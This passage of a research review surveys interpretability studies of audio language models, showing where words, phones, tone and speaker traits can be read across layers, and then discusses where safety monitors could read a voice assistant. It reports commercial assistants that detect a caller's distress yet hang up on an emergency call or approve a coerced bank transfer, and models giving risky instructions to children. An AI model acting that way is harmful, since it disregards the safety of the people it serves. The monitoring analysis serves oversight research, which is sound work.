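Billa found that Qwen2-Audio agreed with its matched cascade much less than Ultravox did with its own, with a kappa of 0.54 on sentiment and at most 0.85 on any task where a transcript should be enough. Billa attributes this to architecture, describing Qwen2-Audio as a model built on Qwen2-7B that uses cross-attention, in which the language model's layers look up the encoder's output through separate connections.

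Neither detail matches the technical report. Chu and colleagues describe only a pooling layer between the encoder and the language model and don't mention cross-attention. Billa's later paper describes the same model as having a linear adapter. Chu and colleagues also name the language model as Qwen-7B, which is older than Qwen2-7B, as does *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of hallucination in audio language models. Billa's own measurements fit the older model. The layers run up to number 31 and each state has about 4,096 values, matching the 32 layers and width of 4,096 that *Qwen-Audio* (2023) gives for Qwen-7B.

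The matched cascade for Qwen2-Audio was therefore probably not matched. Its moderate agreement could come from a difference between two language models, which the method is supposed to remove. This would explain why switching to the supposedly matched cascade barely helped, and lowered the kappa for sentiment from 0.62 to 0.54. The probe and logit lens results don't depend on the cascade, so this problem doesn't affect them. But cross-attention can't explain why letters are readable from layer 0.

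### Models trained on mixed speech and text

The models that Sternberg and colleagues studied have 500 numbered units of sound in their vocabulary alongside ordinary text tokens, and the logit lens can return either. For spoken input, they added up the probability on speech units and on text tokens at every layer. In a 28-layer model built on Llama 3.2 3B, speech units had most of the probability up to about layer 2, text tokens from there to layer 25, and speech units again from layer 26. The text vocabulary is far larger, which could have skewed the totals, but the pattern was the same when they counted only the 200 most likely entries.

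A high share of text doesn't mean the text is right, so the researchers also checked whether the spoken word was among the top ten candidates, using 282 short synthetic prompts such as "The capital of France is". The logit lens recovered 62% of the words, the latent lens 68% and linear probes 88%. Unspoken words of similar frequency were among the top ten 15% of the time with the latent lens and 9% with the probes.

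In these figures, a word counts as recovered if it appears at any layer and at any position within the word, so they provide little information about depth. At single layers, recovery was highest in the later middle layers and dropped sharply near the output. It was also often brief. Of the words the logit lens recovered at least once, 38% stayed in the top ten for five layers in a row and only 11% for fifteen. Text may dominate for more than twenty layers, but a monitor that read only one of them would miss many of the words.

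The model also starts to identify words while the speaker is still saying them. The logit lens first decoded "white" as "why" and "kingdom" as "king", then produced the correct words as more of the sound arrived. Sometimes the final result was a similar but wrong word, such as "line" for "lime". A state from the middle of a word may therefore represent a different word.

Nobody trained these models to transcribe. In the mixed sequences, each word appears either as text or as sound, never as both, so the model doesn't see a spoken word next to its spelling. To find out where the internal transcription comes from, Sternberg and colleagues trained versions of the Llama model with different starting points and different data:

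| Starting point | Training data | Spoken word in the logit lens's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | Speech, text and one third mixed sequences | 48.8% |
| Text model | Speech, text and two thirds mixed sequences | 49.1% |
| Text model | Speech, text and five sixths mixed sequences | 2.7% |
| Text model | Speech and text, never mixed | 3.8% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random weights | Speech and text, never mixed | 5.8% |
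| Random weights | Speech, text and one third mixed sequences | 2.2% |

Transcription requires both mixed sequences and starting from a text model. There is almost none when a text model trains on separate speech and text, or when a model trains on mixed sequences from random weights. A possible explanation is that mixed sequences force the model to use speech to predict written words, and a text model already has layers that predict them well. The easiest solution would then be to convert the speech into something those layers can use. It is harder to explain why transcription collapses when five sixths of the data is mixed. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that this leaves too little pure speech and pure text.

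The versions that transcribed a larger share of the words also scored higher on a test of factual knowledge (rank correlation 0.70). Sternberg and colleagues gave each model pairs of spoken statements, such as one that a banana is yellow and one that it is red, and checked which it rated as more probable. But the weaker models include some that started from random weights or never saw text, and these would score lower for other reasons. Sternberg and colleagues didn't erase or patch the transcription, so whether the models use it is still unknown.

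### Gemma 4 12B: from waveform to phones in eleven layers

In an encoder-free model, the language model has to do all the speech processing. Rahul and colleagues played 4,620 recorded sentences to Gemma 4 12B without any written instruction, so that a prompt couldn't influence the states, and probed all 48 layers. At the input, the probe couldn't detect pitch at all. Probing explained 93% of the variation in pitch by layer 4 and 94% of the variation in loudness by layer 5. The phone probe performed best at layer 11.

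Probes also detected the starts of words best at layer 11, with a macro-F1 of 0.76, against 0.47 for always giving the most common answer. A new word usually begins with a new phone, so a probe could do well by detecting only a change of sound. To rule this out, Rahul and colleagues had a probe distinguish the start of a word from a change of phone inside a word. It scored 0.85, again at layer 11. The model therefore represents something specific to the starts of words, though this could be stress, timing or the sounds that English words tend to begin with.

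After layer 11, the score for phones fell from 0.65 to 0.13 by layer 24 and to 0.08 at the top, while pitch was still partly readable halfway up. Rahul and colleagues didn't probe the identity of words or their meaning, so these results don't show whether the sounds have turned into words by then.

Harwath and colleagues measured how closely each layer matches phones, word identity and other properties of words, using the canonical correlation method that Pasad and colleagues had used on speech encoders. They tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small, which has 42 layers. In Gemma, the match with phones was highest at layer 8 and the match with word identity at layer 9. The matches with parts of speech and broad categories of word meaning also peaked at layer 9, then fell quickly. In Inkling-Small, the match with phones peaked at layer 7 and the match with words at layer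 9.

The two maps of Gemma differ by three layers on where phones are clearest. This difference matters little, because the phone probe did almost as well at layer 8 as at its peak, and the studies used different recordings, measures and versions of the model. More importantly, both maps show that the sounds and words of a sentence are clearest in roughly the first quarter of the network and hard to read after that.

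Harwath and colleagues also compared each layer with sentence embeddings, vectors that a text model computes from the transcript to represent the content of the whole sentence. The match began to grow at layer 10, just as word identity started to fade, and stayed high through the top layer. They interpret this as words combining into the meaning of the sentence. But a sentence embedding also depends heavily on which words the sentence contains, so a layer that encoded the topic but not who did what to whom might match it nearly as well. Neither study tests whether Gemma's states decode as written words, as Ultravox's do. Gemma may go from sounds to sentence content without passing through anything like a transcript.

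Harwath and colleagues ran a causal test of where the early stage ends. They took questions that require both a picture and a recording, and processed the text, picture and sound separately up to a chosen layer before letting the model combine them. Gemma's accuracy stayed near its usual 40% when they were combined at any layer up to 12. It fell when they were combined later, eventually to the 25% expected from guessing. The model therefore needs the layers after the 12th, but not the first 12, to relate the sound to the question. The audio encoder in the smaller Gemma 4 models also has 12 main layers, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, though this may be a coincidence.

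These early layers preserve less detail than a dedicated encoder. When Harwath and colleagues trained small recognisers on them, the recognisers got 11.1% of phonemes wrong, compared with 5.4% for the 12-layer HuBERT. The two performed equally well at keyword spotting. It may therefore be harder to build a monitor for Gemma that needs exact words than one that only detects a few keywords.

### Why no layer number carries over

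| Design | Model and language model layers | Where letters, phones or words are easiest to read | What happens near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and language model | Qwen2-Audio, 32 | Letters at layers 0–20; text by logit lens at 28–31 | Letters become harder to read |
| Encoder and language model | Ultravox, 32 | Layer 31, for letters and text | Text is at its clearest |
| Mixed speech and text | Llama 3.2 3B version, 28 | Text dominates layers 2–25; words clearest in the later part of that range | The model returns to speech units |
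| No encoder | Gemma 4 12B, 48 | Phones at layers 8–11; word identity at layer 9 | Phones are mostly gone by layer 24; sentence content remains |

Layer 9 would be a good place for a monitor in Gemma, but a monitor at the same layer in Ultravox would detect almost no text. Choosing the layer by relative depth doesn't solve this, because the last layer is the best place to decode words from Ultravox and one of the worst in the Llama model.

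The differences follow from each network's input and required output. Gemma has to do the early processing that the encoder does in Qwen2-Audio. The Llama model has to predict units of sound, so its last layers must shift away from text. Ultravox only has to produce text, so its top layers don't need to shift back towards sound. Training also matters, since Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox have the same type of encoder and the same number of layers but nearly opposite profiles for letters.

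Even within one model, the depth depends on the measurement. Letters become harder to read towards the top of Qwen2-Audio, but Billa found that information about which words a recording contains roughly doubled through the language model's layers, in both Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. Billa's probe averaged over the whole sequence instead of reading single positions. A word can become easier to detect somewhere in a sentence while its spelling becomes harder to read at the moment it is spoken.

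Information can also move to other positions. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) blocked the connections between chosen positions in five layers at a time and measured how much worse four audio language models, including Qwen3-Omni, performed. Transcription suffered most when the reply couldn't draw directly on the audio positions. Question answering depended more on the written prompt drawing on the audio and the reply drawing on the prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the transcription test used audiobooks, while the questions covered a much wider range of sounds. But it suggests that when a user asks a question, much of the information the model needs has left the audio positions before it starts to answer.

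In Inkling-Small, an extreme case, the states at the audio positions hardly change with the question. But the model's accuracy on the questions about pictures and recordings dropped from 44% to about 37% when Harwath and colleagues combined the parts too late. They traced the drop to the markers that separate text, picture and sound in the input, whose states changed sharply after layer 12. A map of only the audio positions would not show this change.

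### Speech that resembles text can still lead to different answers

If a spoken question becomes text at some layer, the model should treat it like a typed one after that layer. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* by giving four audio language models the same questions as speech and as text. They matched each stretch of speech with the corresponding piece of text and compared the models' states using CKA, the similarity measure used earlier for speech tokenizers.

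In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, which have 28 layers each, speech and text were most alike in the middle layers, but they did not meet at a single layer. On one set of questions, a given speech layer was about equally similar to six text layers. In Qwen2-Audio the similarity was weak throughout, even though its letters are easy to read. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) reports that speech and text states point in increasingly similar directions with depth while the distance between them grows. How similar they look in the top layers therefore depends on whether the measure accounts for distance.

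Speech and text produced similar states in the middle layers, but not always the same answers. Hsu and colleagues measured how strongly Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the right answer at each layer. For questions it answered correctly only when they were typed, it favoured the right answer more strongly in the typed version by the last six layers, well after the layers where speech and text looked most alike. The model scored 72.7% on a set of reasoning problems when they were written and 59.9% when they were spoken. A cascade scored 67.4%, so here the language model did better with a transcript than with the audio. On a general knowledge test, however, the model scored 70.2% from speech and the cascade scored 59.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that audio language models are just cascades in another form.

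Most of the gap in reasoning came from one kind of puzzle, which requires tracking who is lying and who is telling the truth along a chain of statements. Qwen2.5-Omni solved 89.6% of these puzzles in writing and 52.0% from speech. Mishearing probably explains little of this difference, because a separate speech recogniser got fewer than one word in twenty wrong on a sample of the same recordings. Even when the model represents the words of a spoken puzzle in a form that closely resembles text, it can still reason about them less well than when it reads them.

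## What does the model hold that a transcript would not show?

A caller who sobs "everything's fine" and a caller who says it calmly leave the same transcript. An audio language model's hidden states can contain information from the audio about tone of voice, and about things nobody says, such as which animal is roaring in the background. The evidence for tone of voice is strong and comes from many models, but the evidence for inferred concepts comes mostly from one study, whose best example has a simpler explanation. Many models also fail to act on what their hidden states contain, so detecting a caller's distress in an assistant's hidden states doesn't show that the assistant will respond to it.

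### The workspace account

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests on sound an account that Gurnee and colleagues developed for other inputs earlier in 2026. As Fan and colleagues describe it, language models keep a small set of representations that researchers can read as words and that later steps of the computation use. Gurnee and colleagues call this a global workspace, after a theory of consciousness by the psychologist Bernard Baars. Fan and colleagues use the term only for information available for report, and make no claim about experience.

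Gurnee and colleagues divide a network into three bands. Early "sensory" layers process the input. Layers from about 35% to 80% of the way up form the workspace, where concepts can be read as words, and the last "motor" layers prepare the output. They examined text, code and images, but not sound.

They also introduced the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that first applies a matrix $J_\ell$ to map the states of layer $\ell$ into the final layer's space. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, writes a lens of this form as

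$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}[J_\ell h]\right)$$

where $W_U$ is the model's output matrix. If $J_\ell$ changed nothing, this would be the ordinary logit lens. Fan and colleagues used the logit lens because it is cheaper, and expect it to miss some concepts that the Jacobian lens would find.

### Same question, different sound

Fan and colleagues studied Qwen3-Omni's 48-layer Thinker, using 140 recordings with multiple-choice questions from the MMAU benchmark. At each audio position in layers 17 to 38, they checked how highly the logit lens ranked the first token of each answer option. They counted the option with the highest rank at any of these positions as the lens's answer. They took the layer range from the workspace account rather than tuning it on their own data.

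Some options would rank well with any recording, for example because they are common words. To control for this, Fan and colleagues kept the written question and options the same and replaced the waveform, either with another recording of the same category or with silence. The table shows the lens's accuracy, adjusted for the uneven placement of the right answers. Guessing would score 25%.

| Layers | Real recording | Different recording | Silence |
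|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory, below 35% of depth | 41.0% | 31.8% | 38.0% |
| Workspace, 35–80% | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.8% |
| Motor, above 80% | 48.9% | 26.3% | 34.7% |

The real recording did little better than silence in the early layers, but 18 points better in the middle layers. Fan and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are where the effect of the sound is easiest to separate from a bias towards certain options.

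The sound clearly affects which answer the middle layers favour, but the experiment doesn't show that it affects them more than other layers. Real recordings score no higher in the middle layers than in the early ones, and the gap between recordings and silence opens only because the score for silence drops. Silence also fills fewer audio positions, which gives each option fewer chances at a good rank. A different recording is a fairer comparison, and against it the gap is smallest in the middle band (7.8 points) and largest in the last (22.6 points).

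In layer-by-layer comparisons with silence, the gap became significant around layer 6, about 12% of the way up the model. It was significant at 37 of the 49 depths tested, including 18 of the 22 workspace layers.

The signal is faint, though. With the real recording, the median rank of the right answer was 2,297 out of 152,064 vocabulary entries, compared with 5,040 for a different recording and 26,241 for silence. The lens sometimes ranked a correct word such as "lion" above three alternatives, but its top ten words for a typical recording would not include the answer. Even in recordings where the concept ranked first, it appeared at only 4 to 30% of the audio positions.

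In ten of these clearer cases, Fan and colleagues checked that the lens wasn't producing words at random. The right concept filled 1 to 34% of the positions and layers in the workspace band, while unrelated words such as "banana" and "guitar" filled 0.12%. Qwen2.5-Omni also had a small early gap and a large middle one, but it is an earlier model from the same developer, so the finding covers only one model family.

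### The Nixon clip

Fan and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni to transcribe a recording paired with a question about which president was forced to resign (Nixon). It wrote only the garbled fragment "The ote". When they asked it to describe the recording, it mentioned a president, a politician and a senator, but not Watergate or a scandal.

The logit lens also showed "water" and "gate" each ranking first at neighbouring audio positions. "Scandal" ranked first from the earliest layers. "President" and "Nixon" reached first place around the boundary between the early and middle bands, and the Chinese word for president was still readable in the middle layers.

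Fan and colleagues interpret this as a chain of inference from the event to the person, made without any written reasoning. But the speaker may say "Watergate", "scandal" and "Nixon", and the model may recognise these words internally but fail to write them down. "Water" followed by "gate" is what the internal transcription found in other speech models would produce from a spoken "Watergate". A word that ranks first from the earliest layers is also unlikely to result from several steps of reasoning. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a failed transcription doesn't prove that nobody said the words. A careful human transcript would show whether anyone did.

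The order of the input also limits how the chain can be interpreted. The recording comes before the question, and each position can draw only on what precedes it, so the states at the audio positions can't have been computed to answer the question. At most, the model linked the recording to Nixon regardless of what the user would ask.

Under either explanation, the clip matters to an overseer because the topic could be read from the model's hidden states even though its own transcript was useless. A second example, about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, is weaker because the model's transcript already mentioned the assassination. The hidden states added only the surname, which wasn't readable until the last layers.

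### Associations, other languages and captions

The lens also showed words for things that were not in the recording. For a rolling skateboard, it gave the Chinese for "rolling", then "skate", and then the Chinese for "skiing", which later layers dropped. A monitor that searched for dangerous words would have to allow for this, because "explosion" might appear when a user is only talking about a fire.

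An English word list would also miss a lot, because 38.5% of the top-ranked words in the workspace band were Chinese, even though the recordings and questions were in English. The Chinese word for music ranked first on 30% of music recordings and 6% of the others, so these weren't just common words that the lens favours everywhere.

Fan and colleagues also compared each recording with the model's own written description of it, which did not mention emotion. The model answered "lion" when given a roar, and "lion" was readable across the middle layers, but it answered "wolf" when given only its description. Among 27 recordings where the audio and the description led to different results, the speaker's correct role, such as priest, was readable in 24 of the audio runs and 19 of the text runs. On a larger set of 1,000 questions, the model answered correctly 7.6 percentage points more often from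 the audio than from the description.

### Does the model use these states?

Fan and colleagues took ten recordings that the model answered correctly with the sound intact but incorrectly with it blanked. They copied hidden states at the audio positions from the intact run into the blanked one, one band of layers at a time. States from the early band restored the right answer for all ten, those from the middle band for nine, and those from the last band for none. By the last fifth of the network, the model has evidently taken what it needs from the audio positions. Copying the middle-band states at the written text's positions also restored nine answers, so the information had reached those positions too by the middle band.

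But patching copies the whole state, including everything the lens can't read. The model's answer depends on something at the audio positions, although nobody has shown that it depends on the words the lens displays. A sharper test would remove only the direction for "scandal" and check whether the model still answers "Nixon".

Fan and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time on 40 recordings. Skipping the first layer lowered accuracy by 65 points, while skipping any interior layer lowered it by at most 10, so no single interior layer is essential to the answer. Skipping the last layer prevented a valid answer on the Kennedy recording, but this is one case, and Fan and colleagues note that single answers are noisy.

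### Voice and tone in the speech encoder

Tone of voice can affect a reply only if the encoder preserves it. In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict attributes of the speech from each layer of 11 encoders, including versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Pitch was easiest to predict from layer 0 or 1 in every model. Speaker identity was easiest to predict from a layer in the first third in all but one model, and tempo from a layer in the upper half in all of them. The best layer for emotion was usually near the middle.

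The emotion scores peaked at 91 to 96% on the validation data, but a classifier could score about 84% by always answering "neutral", because about 84% of the recordings came from two collections in which every recording was labelled neutral. A classifier could also learn to recognise those collections from their recording conditions.

Whisper's encoder preserves tone as well, although Whisper is trained only to produce the right text. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of four speakers reading the same sentences in seven styles, including whispered, laughing and sad. They trained probes to identify the style and tested each probe on a speaker it hadn't trained on. Accuracy in Whisper rose from 50% at the first layer to 83% at layer 24 of 32, with chance at 14%. In Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, whose encoders derive from Whisper, the connector lowered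 accuracy by only about four points.

Some encoders preserve tone less well. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, found that Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder barely distinguished four emotions in one collection of recordings with matched wording. Probes on that encoder never exceeded 52%, while probes on three Whisper-derived encoders reached about 72%.

### Layers for the voice and layers for the request

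In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that represent a speaker's age, gender and emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, which each have 28 language model layers. They averaged the hidden states over the audio positions and trained a linear probe on each layer. For all three attributes, accuracy was high at layers 0 to 6, dropped at layer 7 and kept falling, almost to chance at the top.

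By contrast, the accuracy of probes for the intent of spoken commands was low up to layer 6, jumped at layer 7 and declined from layer 15. Yang and colleagues therefore call layers 0 to 6 paralinguistic and layers 7 to 14 semantic. But word counts alone can predict the intent of such commands, so the jump may show where words become easy to identify more than where the model understands the request.

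Another of their tests compares an age the speaker states with one that only the voice reveals. They put a sentence such as "I'm six years old" or "I'm thirty years old" before the same request, in the same voice. From layer 7, the hidden states for the two stated ages became less similar, with a low point at layer 14 and another drop in the deep layers. For the same request in a child's voice and an adult's voice, with no age stated, the states became more similar over those layers. The models therefore separated the requests by stated age, while the difference in voice faded.

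Studies disagree on whether the voice information disappears. In the same Qwen2.5-Omni, Koduru and colleagues could still identify speaking style with 74% accuracy at the last layer, down from 81% at the first. Peng and Nuchged found acted emotion strongly readable in the model's late layers, at the position from which it begins its answer.

The size of the probes' training sets may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues used only 100 recordings for each value, such as "child" or "adult", while each hidden state contains thousands of numbers. A probe trained on so few examples could fail once differences in wording dominate the states, even if the voice information remains. Koduru and colleagues had enough recordings to form 31,896 pairs, and they also averaged over the audio positions. But they studied speaking style, not age or gender, so only a test with the same recordings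 could settle the question.

### Training a model to take the voice into account

Yang and colleagues used their map to decide which layers to train. They used GPT-4.1 to write 4,500 requests for which a good reply depends on the speaker's age, gender or emotion. They then synthesised each request in two contrasting voices and trained the models to answer the two differently. They adjusted only layers 0 to 14 and, during training, attached classifiers to layer 14 to identify the speaker's attribute.

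GPT-4.1 then gave each reply 1 point if it suited the speaker, 0 if it ignored the attribute and −1 if it suited the wrong kind of speaker. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Layers trained | Age | Gender | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | All | 0.915 | 0.955 | 0.393 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 15–27 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0–14, with classifiers | 0.945 | 0.965 | 0.503 |
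| Kimi-Audio | None | −0.005 | 0.085 | 0.018 |
| Kimi-Audio | All | 0.890 | 0.950 | 0.623 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15–27 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0–14, with classifiers | 0.940 | 0.965 | 0.625 |

Late-layer training failed in Kimi-Audio, which supports the map because it suggests that the voice information is hard to recover after layer 14. But training the late layers in Qwen2.5-Omni still raised the age and gender scores to 0.745, so much of that information must have remained. Early layers could also be better places to train for many tasks because more of the network comes after them.

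The largest change was in replies to requests that are risky for children. When a child's voice asked how to repair a broken lamp, the original models usually gave the same instructions they would give an adult. Out of 70 such requests, Qwen2.5-Omni gave a suitable reply to 5 before training and 68 afterwards. Kimi-Audio went from 3 to 69.

None of these requests appeared in the training data, but the voices probably did, because the training and test sets both used 11 synthetic child voices from the same service. In a separate test on gender, Kimi-Audio's rate of suitable replies fell from 96.5% to 68.5% and 75.0% with voices it had not been trained on in that category. Its success with synthetic child voices may therefore not carry over to real children.

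### When an attribute appears and then fades

In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tracked gender, language, emotion and animal sounds through the layers of DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio. They ended each prompt with a phrase such as "The speaker's gender is" and applied the logit lens at the last word. They counted a layer as correct if it ranked the right label above the other possible labels.

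For recordings that a model got right, accuracy generally rose from layer to layer. For those it got wrong, accuracy peaked partway up and then fell. The researchers conclude that later layers can degrade information that earlier ones held. But part of the contrast comes from the method. They sorted the recordings by the last layer's choice, so accuracy has to end at 100% for one group and zero for the other. The failed recordings would show a peak even if the top-ranked label merely changed from layer to layer before settling.

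An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers found the layer that did best on recordings the model got wrong, and added its hidden state to the state five layers later. This raised DeSTA2's accuracy on animal sounds by roughly three percentage points from about 19%, a relative gain of 16.3%. Layers chosen at random helped less.

*AudioLens* also reports that accuracy usually dropped sharply when the last word of the prompt couldn't use the audio positions. The models seem to look up an attribute when prompted for it, without having stored it fully at the earlier text positions. In a normal conversation, where nobody asks how the speaker sounds, a monitor might find the attribute only at the audio positions.

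### From hidden states to answers

Koduru and colleagues compared what probes could detect with what the models said when asked to describe the speaker's tone. Chance is 14.3% throughout.

| Model | Probe, best encoder layer | Probe, last layer | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82.0% | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.3% | 73.6% | 53.7% |
| Chroma | 85.3% | 59.5% | 22.6% |

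Qwen2-Audio's answers depended almost entirely on the words. It described "Go to hell!" as angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles. Qwen2.5-Omni's answers did change with the voice, which Koduru and colleagues attribute to its training to generate speech as well as text.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The researchers trained the probes on the seven style labels, but let the models answer in their own words and then sorted those answers by keyword. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni called one sad reading "sleepy", which counted as wrong even though the model had evidently detected the slow, quiet delivery.

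Peng and Nuchged made a fairer comparison. They used recordings with matched wording and different delivery, such as the same sentence spoken as a statement or as a question. Each model answered from the recording, from the transcript alone, and from the transcript with the delivery described in writing. They then computed

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{recording} - \text{transcript}}{\text{transcript with description} - \text{transcript}}$$

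where each term is the share of cases the model identified. If a model recognises 20% of the questions from the transcript, 80% with the written description and 40% from the recording, its recovery is one third.

Peng and Nuchged found that the model represented the delivery but underused it in 7 of 11 combinations of model and recordings. Qwen2.5-Omni recovered 36% for questions and statements and 48% for one set of acted emotions. DeSTA2.5-Audio recovered nothing for questions and statements and answered "statement" to every recording, although a linear probe could separate the two perfectly in its late layers. The exceptions included Phi-4-Multimodal, which lost information about emotion before it reached the language model, and Audio Flamingo 3, which recovered 92% on the acted emotions.

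Peng and Nuchged also moved a late hidden state towards an average state, such as the one for angry speech. The answers shifted in the expected direction in all 18 contrasts they tested, so the models can use information in this form. Large changes to the hidden state also made models label some neutral recordings as angry, so the method biased the answers without restoring the models' judgement.

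### Why words outweigh the voice

*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on recordings paired with written text that contradicted the voice, for example by calling a female speaker male. On average, the models followed the text in 78% of cases. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from encoder layer 13 onward, and the information was still present after the connector. Yet the paper estimates that the text influenced the answer about 18 times as much as the audio.

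They then stopped Qwen2-Audio from drawing on the false claim in layers 10 to 21 while it wrote a free-form reply. The share of replies that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%. In a multiple-choice version, they cut only the direct link between the claim and the answer, and the share stayed at 98%, so they infer that the claim reaches the answer through other positions in the text. The experiment used written claims, so it doesn't show how the model weighs a speaker's voice against the words spoken.

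Behavioural tests find a similar reliance on words in speech itself. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025) reports that models rely more on the wording when it makes the emotion explicit. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), every model performed at chance when the sentences were neutral and only the voice conveyed pain, but most scored close to the maximum when speakers put their pain into words. Competition from words can't explain every failure, because *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) reports that models also tend to answer "neutral" when a recording contains no words.

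### Sounds that the caption leaves out

A picture can outweigh sound in much the same way. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni on 500 videos, half of them with a soundtrack from another video. A language model scored how faithfully each caption described the sounds. Captions scored 60% when sound and picture matched, but 23% when they conflicted. In one video, Qwen2.5-Omni described the clear sound of a helicopter that was visible but silent.

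Selvakumar and colleagues also applied the logit lens at the audio positions and had the same judge score the decoded words. For the mismatched videos, these words scored 61.4%, far above the captions. The words included names of sound sources that the captions had omitted, such as a drill or a horse, and some of these names were in Chinese.

The two scores aren't strictly comparable. A caption gives one account of the scene, while the decoded words come from many positions and so have more chances to include the right sound. Scoring those words against another video's soundtrack would show how much of the 61.4% comes from the extra chances. But an intervention confirms that the model held more information about the sounds than its caption included. When the researchers stopped the caption from using the picture in the last layers, its description of the sounds improved by about half and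 came close to the level for matching videos.

Selvakumar and colleagues found meaningful sound words mainly in the last five layers, whereas Fan and colleagues emphasise the middle of the network. The two methods set different thresholds. Selvakumar and colleagues read only the top-ranked word at each position, while Fan and colleagues checked which of four options ranked highest. An option can outrank the other three in the middle layers, many layers before it outranks the whole vocabulary.

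### Voice assistants that detect distress and carry on

Commercial assistants show the same gap in their behaviour. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in simulated phone calls with synthetic voices. In one call, the assistant played an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call, and the caller insisted through tears that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five runs, as they did when the caller was calm. In 19 of 20 runs, they also approved a bank transfer that a frightened customer had authorised.

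Three of the four systems usually recognised distress, fear or sarcasm when asked directly whether the speaker sounded that way. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus answered yes for all 20 recordings of each and for none of the calm or sincere ones. The fourth system, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, often couldn't tell the recordings apart. The question told the systems what to listen for, which the phone calls did not, but the results rule out the explanation that the other three couldn't detect the speaker's tone.

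*VoxSafeBench* (2026) similarly reports that, in safety tests, safeguards that work on text often weaken when the relevant cue is in the voice or the background, even though the model can usually detect it.

Bartelds and colleagues also told the systems to pay attention to the caller's voice and not to act on the words alone if the voice suggested danger. With this instruction, the systems escalated the frightened customer's bank call in 15 of 20 runs. In the emergency call, they mentioned the caller's distress more often but still hung up in 19 of 20 runs.

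## Where should a monitor read a voice assistant?

The safest place to start is a separate transcript and a check on every action the assistant tries to take. Both give the monitor text, and researchers have tested detectors for harmful text extensively. A detector on the assistant's hidden states can then cover some of what the text leaves out. Such detectors work fairly well in text models, but only a few studies have tried them on speech, mostly with synthetic or studio voices.

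Suppose a customer calls a bank's voice assistant and says, "Move my savings to the new account." She sounds frightened, and a second voice is whispering to her. The transcript contains her request but probably not the whisper. The speech encoder's hidden states can reflect her fear and the second voice, but not that the new account was added an hour ago. The language model has that information if it came up earlier in the conversation. Its state just before answering may show whether it is about to comply, and its output contains any instruction to transfer the money.

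| Reading point | What it can catch | What it misses | Added delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate transcript | Requests put into words | Tone, speaker, background sounds, misheard words | About 250–320 ms, which can overlap with the reply | A recogniser and a text classifier |
| Speech encoder | Words, tone, other sounds | Typed instructions and earlier messages | About 45–120 ms on a graphics card, including the encoder | A small classifier, if the assistant's own encoder supplies the states |
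| Language model, audio positions | Words and sounds, combined with anything earlier in the input | Anything that comes after the audio | Very little once the states exist | A small classifier, run at many positions |
| State just before answering | The whole request in context, and any plan to refuse | Details the model has dropped; possibly requests it is fully willing to answer | Under 1 ms in one text model | A small classifier, run once |
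| Output | What the assistant says or does, however the user asked | Tone of the reply, if the monitor reads only text | From one word to a whole sentence | A text classifier, plus a recogniser if the monitor checks the audio |

The delays come from different studies and different hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

### A separate transcript

The recogniser doesn't have to be large. Billa compared two cascades that used the same language model but different sizes of Whisper, one with 1.5 billion parameters and the other with 244 million. On clean speech, the smaller recogniser lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 87.8% on film reviews and from 79.3% to 78.7% on commonsense questions, and made no difference on news topics. The larger cascade also labelled emotions in television dialogue better than three open audio language models, scoring 51.8% against their 30.2%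 to 43.6%, though more because those models used the voice poorly than because a transcript conveys emotion well.

A transcript is less reliable when the judgment depends on a single word. Of the film reviews that both Ultravox and its matched cascade misjudged, 66% had transcription errors. One remedy is to train the text classifier on transcripts that contain errors. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) made such transcripts by converting text to synthetic speech and transcribing the speech.

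Some risks never appear in the transcript. Kang and colleagues list gunfire, screams, a child's voice and the cloned voice of a public figure. Sound can also change what an assistant does without changing the transcript. Kang and colleagues' system, AudioGuard, therefore runs two detectors in parallel. One transcribes the speech and classifies the text, while the other classifies the voice and background sounds directly. Simple rules combine the scores, so a developer could choose to block a recording only if it contains both a public figure's voice and misinformation.

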